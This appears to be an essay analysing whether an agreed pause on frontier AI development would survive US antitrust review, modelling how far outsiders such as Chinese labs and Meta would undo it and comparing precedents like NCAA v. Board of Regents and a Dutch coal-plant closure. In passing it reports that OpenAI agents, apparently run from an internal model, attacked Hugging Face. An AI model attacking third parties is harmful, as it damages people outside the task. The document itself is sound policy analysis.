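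The gap can also change within months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported talk of Chinese models falling as much as nine months behind. Chinese state media prefer to compare performance, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at around 3 percent. That figure can't be used in the delay model because it doesn't show how long closing the remaining 3 percent would take.

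If the signatories' stated aim is to give defenders time to repair software, the relevant lag is in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some were within reach of a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and others needed an expert with a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It lagged further in simulated attacks on a whole company network, where it matched a model from almost seven months earlier.

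The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it ran only a few of them, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against assuming that future open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later finding, from October, that GLM-5.3, the next version, was six to seven months behind on hacking, which suggests that the gap has at least stopped shrinking. But the two organisations use different tests, so the apparent change may come from the method.

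The nearest outsider may well be an American company. Amodei also wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Epoch AI's scores support him. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the lead changed hands four times between OpenAI and Google, by margins within the uncertainty of the scores. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with a score that OpenAI and Anthropic had first reached on 5 February. This suggests that Meta was two months behind, though given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be anywhere from zero to about five months.

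If g is 2 and Meta keeps to the normal pace, a six-month pause by the four *Buist* defendants delays the world's best capability by only two months and leaves them four months behind Meta. On these figures, Meta limits the delay more than any Chinese laboratory does. A company that paused alone would delay it even less, because all its American rivals would be outsiders. An agreement adds delay by including the closest rivals, so that the nearest outsider is further behind.

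### How fast outsiders move when the frontier stops

If the lag stays roughly constant, outsiders have been moving at about the frontier's pace, so the signatories have to explain why r would be below 1 during a pause. The usual explanation is chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the overall American advantage at roughly 16 to 1.

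But Chinese laboratories are already short of chips, and they keep up anyway. The shortage would reduce r only if it got worse, which may be happening. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its releases as a result. If the shortage does get worse, a pause would cause more delay, though export controls would not slow Meta.

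A pause could change how much outsiders gain from following the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares following to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader keeps pace with less effort because there is less wind. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. It therefore argues that a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than most people think.

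Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the best-known way to follow the frontier. When researchers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses from this and similar evidence, which it calls patchy, that distillation lets a laboratory come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts think this only partly explains the companies' progress.

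A halt to training would not immediately stop distillation, because the signatories would presumably keep selling their existing models and outsiders could keep learning from them. Outsiders may also have plenty of material already. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Outsiders also copy research. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly because laboratories try harder at something once they know a rival has done it.

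Outsiders get this help only while someone is ahead of them. Once they catch up with the paused signatories, they have no stronger model to distil and no new breakthrough to copy, and they must find out for themselves which experiments fail. So r would probably stay close to 1 until they catch up and fall afterwards. Suppose outsiders start four months behind, move at the normal pace until they catch up, and then slow to half that pace. A six-month pause then produces five months of delay, and a twelve-month pause produces eight. Both results fall between the corresponding rows of the table.

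ChinaTalk's estimate can also be read in a way that is even better for the signatories. If copying can bring Chinese laboratories up to the frontier but never past it, they would pass it only after their independent work reached it, in 13 or 14 months. This reading is probably too optimistic, because a laboratory that has caught up by copying can still build on what it copied.

The effect on r also depends on what the signatories stop doing. If they halt training but keep selling their current models, the frontier stops advancing and outsiders can still learn from it. If they keep training but hold back releases, outsiders lose their supply of new models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories gain about six months by following the Americans, so an extra six-month wait before each release might leave the balance between the two countries roughly unchanged. But holding back releases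 does not delay the development of the most capable models. It only keeps them inside the signatories' laboratories, where they can still do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

A pause might speed outsiders up by sending them customers. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. If a pause stopped American models from improving, customers like him would have less reason to pay extra for them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so even a small shift in customers would give them noticeably more to spend. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue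 lost by American companies would go to Chinese ones.

The frontier's normal pace may be rising. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If outsiders with fewer chips cannot speed up in the same way, their unchanged pace would be a smaller fraction of the frontier's, and r could fall towards 0.5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. For now, a court would have better evidence for an r near 1 than for any particular lower number.

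### Whether outsiders would stop too

The model assumes that outsiders continue. If the nearest one also paused, g would become the lag of the next nearest. If Meta paused, for example, g would rise from about two months to between four and eight.

No AI laboratory heeded the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company less than four months later. Two cases from biology are more encouraging. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Nobody could enforce the request, yet researchers around the world appear to have honoured it until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules seven months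 later.

In the other case, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 on experiments that might help the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals, and they extended it to about a year. The signatories included the heads of the two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, that had caused the alarm. They had already finished the disputed experiments, and both published their results during the pause, so it delayed further work but not the findings that people were worried about.

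Both pauses held largely because few capable scientists stayed outside them. The techniques were still rare, most of the laboratories depended on public grants, and neither group had customers to lose to a rival. AI companies, however, compete for customers, and some outsiders answer to a government that is suspicious of American restraint.

China's reactions in 2026 give little reason to expect it to follow a Western slowdown. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that, as of July, Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That month China launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and President Xi Jinping urged countries to embrace open-source AI. Tom's Hardware reports that, after Amodei's September essay, China Daily called his plan a "club whose membership rules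 have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

China has shown some willingness to cooperate on AI safety. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on the subject, and it has since agreed to a dialogue with Washington. But a Chinese laboratory that wanted to match a Western pause would need some assurance that the signatories were keeping to it, and the signatories would want the same assurance from the laboratory. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking what a data centre is computing.

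Meta looks no more likely to follow. Mark Zuckerberg argues that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, which implies that competition already supplies the caution a pause is meant to add. Meta's publishing policy also matters, because if the company stayed outside a pause and published its best model, every other outsider could start from a model perhaps two months behind the signatories'. Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024, but Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving towards closed ones, with open versions to follow eventually.

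### What a race does to caution

Besides wanting delay, the signatories hope that whoever reaches a dangerous capability first will handle it carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" (how much it minds losing) if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

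When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its level of care at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, so that a rival's success is worth nothing to the loser. If the leader sets its care at 0.3, the follower can win only by taking no care at all, which makes disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying. If the leader set its care at 0.5, the follower could win with care just under 0.2, and an almost one-in-five chance of a safe victory would be better than losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it could raise its care to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

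The model gives the signatories a reason to make an agreement. Without an agreement, the leader is only slightly ahead of its closest American rival, so it has little room for caution. If the closest rivals agree to restrain themselves together, their room for caution depends on their longer lead over the nearest outsider.

But a pause reduces that margin. In the table's most favourable case, a six-month pause delays the frontier by the full six months, but the lead shrinks from four months to one. If a month of lead always gives the same capability advantage, the signatories can take only a quarter as much care afterwards without falling behind. They come out ahead only if research during the pause has greatly reduced how much capability they must give up to take care. If they fall behind, outsiders decide how much care to take. Industry observers cited by Hajdari think that many Chinese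 laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability instead.

This helps explain why Amodei, who wants to slow the frontier, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Signatories who share that view would end a pause before outsiders caught up. Each month of pause would then produce a month of delay, but the pause would be short.

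*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that teams can take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is a concern for any scheme that depends on shared test results. However, its model is very simple, with a single winner and a single chance of disaster. All its teams weigh risk in the same way, so it cannot represent a developer that is careful on principle.

### What the delay model leaves out

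The published lags compare models that developers have released or at least let others test. Signatories may have better models that no one outside the developer has seen, like the OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack. If the signatories' unreleased models are three months ahead of their released ones and the outsiders have no better unreleased models, the true g is three months longer than the published one, and a long pause causes more delay than the public figures suggest. Theft would shorten g, since an outsider that stole those models would have almost no lag left. IFP wants companies to publish the difference between their internal and released models, which the law does not generally require. Without that information, a plaintiff and a defendant could argue for very different values of g.

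The model also leaves out what happens after the pause ends. The signatories would still have most of the world's computing power, and any ideas their researchers had developed during the pause, so they might advance unusually fast for a while. If they made up two months of a six-month delay, the lasting delay would be four months. Signatories that had fallen behind could also copy the outsiders. Epoch AI notes that large laboratories already copy smaller ones, especially those that publish their models. The table's eight-month deficit for the signatories and its delay figures are therefore probably both too high.

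Dangerous abilities do not always advance at the same pace as general ones. Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in general use, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A general benchmark would have suggested that a pause could delay very little, even though the signatories still had a substantial lead in hacking.

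That lead is hard to convert into months because hacking ability is growing so quickly. In November 2025 the UK's AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an outsider four months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leaders can.

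A weaker model can do more damage than a stronger one if nobody controls how people use it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the government tests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In October, Epoch AI researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's summary. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, so a pause by closed developers would not delay such attacks.

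## What the law makes of a restraint that outsiders can undo

If outsiders reduce a twelve-month pause to four months of real delay, the signatories have a legal problem as well as a practical one. At the second step of the rule of reason, they must prove that the pause actually produces the benefit they claim. A case about college football shows what proof the Supreme Court expects.

### The football plan

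In the early 1980s the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television and fixed the fees, which did not depend on demand. One weekend in 1981, more than 200 stations carried a game between Oklahoma and the University of Southern California, both ranked in the top five, while four stations carried The Citadel against Appalachian State. All four teams received the same amount.

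In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the NCAA had a "heavy burden" of justifying its television plan for college football because the plan raised prices and reduced output. The NCAA's most promising justification was competitive balance. Fans prefer even contests, so stopping a few teams from dominating can make the whole sport more attractive. The Court accepted this aim as legitimate but found the plan "not even arguably tailored" to it. The plan restricted one source of income without limiting what a college could spend on football. The Court saw no evidence that it made teams any more equal than a limit on alumni donations would have. College basketball had stayed competitive without a similar plan. The trial court had also found that people would watch more football if the plan ended, which suggests the plan was not making football more attractive.

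The NCAA also said it was protecting ticket sales at untelevised games. Studies from the 1950s gave this claim some support, but the trial court found no evidence that it was still true. On some Saturdays, the plan itself put nine hours of football on television during the games it was supposed to protect.

A pause could fail in the same way even if every developer joined. If the signatories limited the computing power they use for training but remained free to improve their models by other means, they would restrict one input without controlling the result, as the NCAA did. The NCAA at least had few outsiders to worry about, because any college that wanted to compete needed its approval. The signatories would have to show that the pause works despite developers they cannot control, and a court would want current evidence of how close those developers' models are to the signatories' own.

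Justice White, in a dissent joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought amateur college sport was a public good that a fully competitive market would probably not supply, because no college could trust its rivals to keep the same standards. AI laboratories say almost the same about safety. But White was defending an association that bound all the main competitors, whereas a laboratory that joins a partial pause still has rivals it can't trust.

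### Five Dutch coal plants

The closest precedent on leakage is a Dutch plan to close coal plants. In September 2013, employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed a national energy agreement, part of which had four electricity producers closing five coal-fired plants in 2016 and 2017. The plants dated from the 1980s and had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The producers' trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether competition law allowed the planned closures.

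The answer depended on Article 101(3) of the EU Treaty, which exempts an agreement that restricts competition if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote progress, users must receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain.

In ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, the authority accepted that a cleaner environment can count as a benefit, which is more generous than the Supreme Court was to the engineers. It then estimated what the closures would do in an average year between 2016 and 2021:

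| Effect | Amount per year | Value to Dutch electricity users |
|---|---|---|
| Less carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | Nothing counted |
| Less nitrogen oxide | 1,500 tonnes at €9.40 per kg | About €14 million |
| Less sulphur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes at €5.40 per kg | About €11 million |
| Less fine dust | 100 tonnes at €44.30 per kg | About €4 million |
| Dearer electricity | Wholesale price up 0.9 percent | A loss of €75 million |

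ACM rounded the benefits to €30 million, which left users €45 million a year worse off.

The carbon saving was the plan's main attraction, but ACM gave it no value because of the EU's emissions trading system. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations and other large polluters, and each company needs an allowance for every tonne it releases. If five Dutch plants close, their owners need fewer allowances, and companies elsewhere can buy and use the rest. ACM said in a press release that the emissions are "merely transferred elsewhere".

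Leakage alone does not explain the result. The Netherlands also had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so other Dutch polluters could have used up the reductions from the closures. ACM still counted those reductions as a benefit, because the country would avoid the cost of other measures to stay under the ceilings. Cutting carbon would also become cheaper for others, but that saving would be spread across Europe, and very little of it would reach the Dutch users who were paying for the closures.

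The trade association claimed more benefits. It said that the producers would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, and its consultants estimated that higher electricity prices would save €18 million a year in subsidies for wind and solar power. ACM saw no direct causal link between the closures and these benefits, and €18 million would not have filled the gap. The association also hoped that cheaper allowances would persuade the EU to issue fewer of them later, but ACM found that too uncertain to count. Where estimates were uncertain, ACM did not give the companies the benefit of the doubt, because they had the burden of proof.

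ACM had already found the agreement's benefits insufficient, so it did not investigate whether the companies could have cut pollution in a less restrictive way. It did suggest that they look for one.

Critics complained that ACM had taken too narrow a view. Henk Don replied for its board, in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, that the test in competition law is whether the benefits compensate the buyers who pay the higher price, not whether closing the plants would be good for society. Without that requirement, he argued, producers could choose a public interest for themselves and harm their customers in its name. A government can make one group pay for another's benefit, but it needs democratic approval. According to a government letter published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the organisations behind the energy agreement accepted ACM's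 conditions and looked for other measures.

### Where coal and AI differ

ACM's opinion was informal and would not bind an American court, but its reasoning is still a useful guide to how a sceptical authority would treat a pause. Signatories might argue, for example, that a Western pause would encourage Beijing to join or Congress to legislate. That argument resembles the producers' hope that the EU would issue fewer allowances, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

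The comparison is weaker on leakage. Under the European cap, leakage was complete, because every tonne the Dutch plants saved became a tonne that someone else was allowed to emit. A laboratory that cancels a training run does not give its rivals a permit to train, since they could already do so, and while they are behind, the pause still causes some delay. The nearest thing to an allowance is computing power. If Google rented its idle chips to an outsider during a pause, it would pass on capacity much as the coal companies would have passed on allowances.

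Carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, while the danger from an AI model depends on who runs it and how carefully. Outsiders therefore cannot cancel a reduction in accidents at the signatories' own laboratories. But a pause could leave everyone in more danger than before if it lets a careless developer take the lead. The coal agreement did not carry this risk, because extra emissions elsewhere could at most have cancelled the Dutch saving.

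Finally, ACM could multiply tonnes of emissions by widely accepted prices, but no such price exists for a month's delay in dangerous capabilities. If a court treats uncertainty as ACM did, the lack of a price will count against the signatories.

### Strong outsiders and harm to customers

Outsiders who can undo a pause's safety benefit may also protect customers. If a subscriber can switch to an equally good model from a company that has not paused, the pause does her little harm. The plaintiffs in *Buist* therefore have to be careful about how strong they say the outsiders are, because strong outsiders make the pause look both less useful and less harmful to the plaintiffs.

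The NCAA had the reverse problem. It argued that it had no market power (the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow) because broadcasters could replace college football with other programmes. The Court pointed out that this argument would defeat the NCAA's claim to be protecting ticket sales. If other programmes were just as good, fans would stay at home and watch those, and the NCAA could fill its stadiums only by banning all television during games. Signatories who tell a judge that Meta and DeepSeek keep them competitive would undermine their own safety argument in the same way.

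The coal case shows why strong outsiders may reduce a pause's benefits more than its harms. The producers argued that they had only 7 percent of a market covering north-western Europe. Even after allowing for imported electricity, ACM estimated a cost of €75 million a year, but it treated the carbon saving as completely lost. Only power companies that could sell into the Netherlands could affect Dutch prices, while any company in the trading system could use the spare carbon allowances.

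With AI, too, the outsider that defeats the safety goal may not be the one that customers would switch to. The examples in this table are simplified:

| | Customers could switch to the outsider | Customers could not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider matches the dangerous capability | Meta, if it is close behind in both respects: little safety gained, little harm to customers | A developer with a powerful unreleased model: little safety gained, full harm to customers |
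| Outsider does not match it | Moonshot's Kimi K3, strong in general use but weak at hacking: safety gained, little harm to customers | The Institute of Foundation Models, about six months behind, during a three-month pause: safety gained, full harm to customers |

Kimi K3 is the signatories' best case in the table, because subscribers who want a general assistant could switch to it while the pause would still delay the most dangerous hacking abilities. Plaintiffs would rather cite the unreleased internal OpenAI model behind most of the July attack. That model had no paying customers, and an outsider running something similar would remove the safety benefit without giving subscribers an alternative. The signatories' justification matters most in the case of the Institute of Foundation Models, because there the pause does what they promised and their customers bear the full burden.

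An outsider's model can also be a good substitute for some customers and a poor one for others. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the July attack, because Claude's safeguards restrict questions about cybersecurity. It instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model that was weaker but better for that job. A company whose software is built around Claude, however, may be unable to switch. If a pause lasts twelve months and outsiders are four months behind and moving at the normal pace, a customer who can switch freely waits at most four extra months for a better model, while one who cannot switch waits twelve. The safety benefit lasts only four months in either case.

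Even where customers can switch easily, the signatories might not escape liability. The Court told the NCAA that a lack of proven market power "does not justify a naked restriction on price or output". A judge who saw the pause as a simple limit on output would demand a justification however many competitors remained. The Court also thought that the NCAA had market power, partly because advertisers paid extra to reach football audiences. If customers kept paying far more for Claude than a Chinese model would cost them, that would be similar evidence against Anthropic. So close competitors outside the pause are sure to damage the safety defence, but they may do little to defeat the claim of harm.

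### Whether a partial benefit is enough

The obvious reply is that four months of delay are better than none. Under the rule of reason, a restraint need not achieve its whole purpose. *Board of Regents* gives this reply some support. The Court objected that the television plan did nothing identifiable for competitive balance, and it relied on a finding that the NCAA's other rules were enough to preserve balance as far as the NCAA could. ACM likewise counted the cleaner air as a benefit while rejecting the carbon saving. A court would probably accept a partial benefit if the signatories could prove one.

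But it would count only the benefit that outsiders don't undo, while customers bear the whole restraint. NL Times' *Closing all Dutch coal plants by 2020 to cost €7 billion* (2016) describes a later study for the Dutch government, which estimated that closing every coal plant in the country would cut national carbon emissions by 31 percent, but that the net reduction would be only 9 percent because coal plants elsewhere in Europe would supply the missing power. A 9 percent reduction is still a benefit, but each percentage point costs more than three times as much as it would without leakage. Subscribers who wait twelve months for four months of delay get a similarly poor return.

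A smaller benefit is also easier for an alternative to match. The plaintiff only has to identify a measure that achieves four months of delay, and a shorter pause might be enough. If outsiders continue at the normal pace, a four-month pause would produce the same delay as a twelve-month one. A court could therefore find eight of the twelve months unnecessary without considering regulation or any other kind of measure. To justify the full twelve months, the signatories would have to show that outsiders slow down once they catch up, or that the extra months serve some other goal.

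Some benefits of a delay do not shrink in proportion to its length. Safety researchers who get four months instead of twelve can still finish some of their experiments. But a hospital that needs six months to repair its software and gets four may be almost as exposed as before, since an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If the signatories justify a pause by the time it gives defenders, they should be able to say how long repairs take.

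They must also leave out any delay that would have happened without the agreement. ACM gave the coal producers no credit for the years from 2022, because it expected all five plants to have closed by then for commercial reasons. OpenAI had already paused some of its work after the July attack, before Amodei published his proposal. A plaintiff would argue that OpenAI's own decision caused the resulting delay, and that only the further delay added by the agreed pause should count in its favor.

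### Forcing outsiders to stop

Signatories might try to stop outsiders from undermining their pause. The three taxi firms could persuade the town's only petrol station not to serve the fourth firm until it, too, stops driving after midnight. AI companies could press chip suppliers to refuse an outsider's orders, agree not to rent it cloud computing, or jointly cut off its access to their models. If that worked, the pause would delay dangerous capabilities for longer. But the pause would also become a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone or to get others to refuse. Courts sometimes condemn such boycotts per se.

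The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) concerned dressmakers and textile companies who wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs and selling the copies more cheaply. The designs had no patent or copyright protection. Guild members registered their designs with it and refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. They had considerable power over those shops. Members sold 42 percent of women's dresses priced above $10.75, according to Guild figures quoted in the Second Circuit's *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940).

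The Guild argued that copying was itself a wrong and that its boycott was a reasonable response, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Fashion Guild v. Trade Comm'n*, neither the reasonableness of the boycott nor the immorality of copying could justify a private group acting as an "extra-governmental" regulator. AI laboratories have a similar complaint about distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of copying Claude. If the signatories together refused to serve any business that also used a distilled Chinese model, they would be doing almost exactly what the Guild did. A safety purpose would give them a better motive than the dressmakers had, but they would still be private companies deciding which competitors may sell what.

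The law has since become less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled a member, Pacific, without explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the ordinary price, but it lost a yearly rebate that had recently been worth about $10,000. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition.

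It also described the usual features of the boycotts it had condemned per se. They often cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needed, the companies behind them were frequently dominant, and there was generally no plausible argument that the boycotts made the market work better. A boycott does not need all of these features to be illegal per se.

The signatories' refusal to deal stops an outsider only if the outsider needs what they are withholding, but that need also makes the refusal look like an illegal boycott. If the outsider can easily rent computing power from someone else, the refusal is easier to defend but does little for safety. Access to models is a less certain case. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese laboratories gain by following American ones suggests that cutting them off would hurt them, but that they could carry on. Chips are probably the clearest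 case, because a laboratory cannot train a competitive model without them. If the boycott is per se illegal, giving the outsider notice and a hearing would not make it lawful, because the Court said that "no amount of procedural protection would save it".

A successful boycott would also remove the argument that customers can go elsewhere. If Meta could no longer train better models, it would stop undermining the safety goal, but *Buist* subscribers would have one fewer company to switch to.

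The signatories have more freedom over their own projects. Suppose they run a joint safety-testing programme and expel a member that breaks the pause. The Court accepted in *Northwest* that a cooperative needs reasonable rules and the power to enforce them, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason to the expulsion. That could change if cloud providers or large customers began to require the programme's certificate before hosting or buying a model. The Court's examples of boycotts condemned per se include *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), in which a manufacturer was denied a certification its product needed.

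## How courts compare a restraint with its alternatives

American courts ask twice whether a restraint is reasonably necessary. They first ask when deciding whether it is ancillary to a legitimate joint activity, and the parties to the restraint generally have to prove necessity. An output limit that is not ancillary may fall under the per se rule, so attaching a pause to a joint safety-testing programme might help its signatories before a court considers any alternative. Courts ask again at the third step of the rule of reason, where the plaintiff proposes another way to achieve the same benefit and generally has to disprove necessity.

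### Whether the pause supports anything else

The first inquiry goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). Six makers of cast-iron pipe had divided up cities among themselves and rigged the bidding for contracts. They argued that they were preventing ruinous competition and charging reasonable prices. Judge William Howard Taft rejected this defense. He required a restraint to be "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" (quoted in Hemphill, 2016, *Less Restrictive Alternatives in Antitrust Law*) and necessary to protect what the other party had bargained for. For example, a baker who sells his shop may promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise his old customers might follow him and the buyer would lose the business he had paid for. The pipe makers' agreement failed this test because they had no other bargain to protect.

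*Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986) is an example of a successful defence. Atlas moved household goods across the United States through a network of local firms. Some of these firms also arranged long-distance moves on their own account, and Atlas feared they would use its name, training and equipment to win that business. It announced that it would drop any firm that kept arranging its own long-distance moves without setting up a separate company for them. Judge Robert Bork upheld the policy because Atlas would have little reason to pay for shared services that the local firms could use for free. He also declined to ask whether a slightly milder policy would have protected Atlas almost as well.

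The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for strong enforcement, says that a defendant must prove ancillarity with evidence that the restraint is reasonably related to the joint activity and reasonably necessary for its benefits. Putting the restraint in the same contract as the activity is not enough. The Institute relies on *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, where the appeals court in Chicago called ancillarity a defence that a plaintiff need not anticipate in the complaint. McDonald's had barred its restaurants from hiring one another's workers and defended the ban as part of its franchise agreement. But it had already dropped the ban and kept the franchises, which the Institute takes as proof that the two were separable.

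A bare pause is in the same position as the pipe makers' agreement, while a pause attached to joint testing raises the same problem as the McDonald's case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* mentions a safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran jointly in 2025 on publicly released models. The companies did not need a pause to do this, so a plaintiff could argue that joint testing works without one.

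The signatories' best answer is that unreleased models are different. A laboratory that reports a dangerous result to its rivals also shows them how far it has got, and they can overtake it if it then stops work. A promise by the rivals to hold back similar models for a while would protect the reporting laboratory, much as the baker's promise protects the buyer of his shop. This could justify short holds after a failed test, but not a general agreement to develop AI more slowly, because laboratories can share test results without one.

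### Substantially less restrictive alternatives

If the court applies the rule of reason and the signatories prove a benefit, the plaintiff has to do more than describe a less restrictive agreement. The leading statement of this rule is Justice Gorsuch's opinion for a unanimous Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The NCAA had limited the education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships, that colleges could offer their athletes. It complained that the trial court had required it to prove its limits were the least restrictive means of preserving demand for college sport.

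The Court agreed with the NCAA that antitrust law does not require businesses to use the least restrictive means. A skilled lawyer can imagine a less restrictive version of most joint arrangements, and the Court, quoting Bork's opinion in *Rothery*, did not want their legality to depend on fine judgments about efficiency. The NCAA still lost because the trial court had found its limits "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". The evidence showed that education-related benefits had little to do with why people watch college sport, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Sherman Act Bars NCAA From Limiting Education-Related Benefits* explains.

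In *Rule or Reason?*, Carrier and Lemley (2025) call the Court's discussion of alternatives "close to incomprehensible". They point out that if a defendant loses whenever a less restrictive alternative exists, then only the least restrictive option is lawful, which is the rule the Court said it was rejecting. To reconcile the two statements, they suggest the Court may have meant that defendants win near-ties, that a proposed alternative must be feasible, or that it must be substantially less restrictive.

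The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, reads *Alston* in the last of these ways, and its law governs *Buist*. The court requires an alternative to be "virtually as effective" as the restraint, "without significantly increased cost". Three of its cases show how hard it can be for plaintiffs to meet this standard.

*County of Tuolumne v. Sonora Community Hospital* (2001) is the most useful case for the laboratories, because it upheld a safety rule. A hospital allowed doctors to perform caesarean sections only if they were board certified or had completed a 36-month residency. The county and a doctor excluded by the rule proposed assessing doctors individually, for example through letters of recommendation. The court was not persuaded that this would protect patients as well at a similar cost. Signatories could use the case to defend fixed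 safety thresholds against a plaintiff who wants looser, case-by-case judgments of models. The analogy is limited, however, because the signatories would be deciding what their competitors could sell, whereas the hospital was deciding who could operate in its own building.

In *O'Bannon v. NCAA* (2015), the court considered two alternatives to a limit on athletes' scholarships that left them several thousand dollars short of the full cost of attending college. It accepted raising the limit to the full cost, because fans would still regard the players as amateurs. It rejected putting up to $5,000 a year in trust for each player until he left college, because it thought that players who received cash would no longer be amateurs, even if they had to wait for it.

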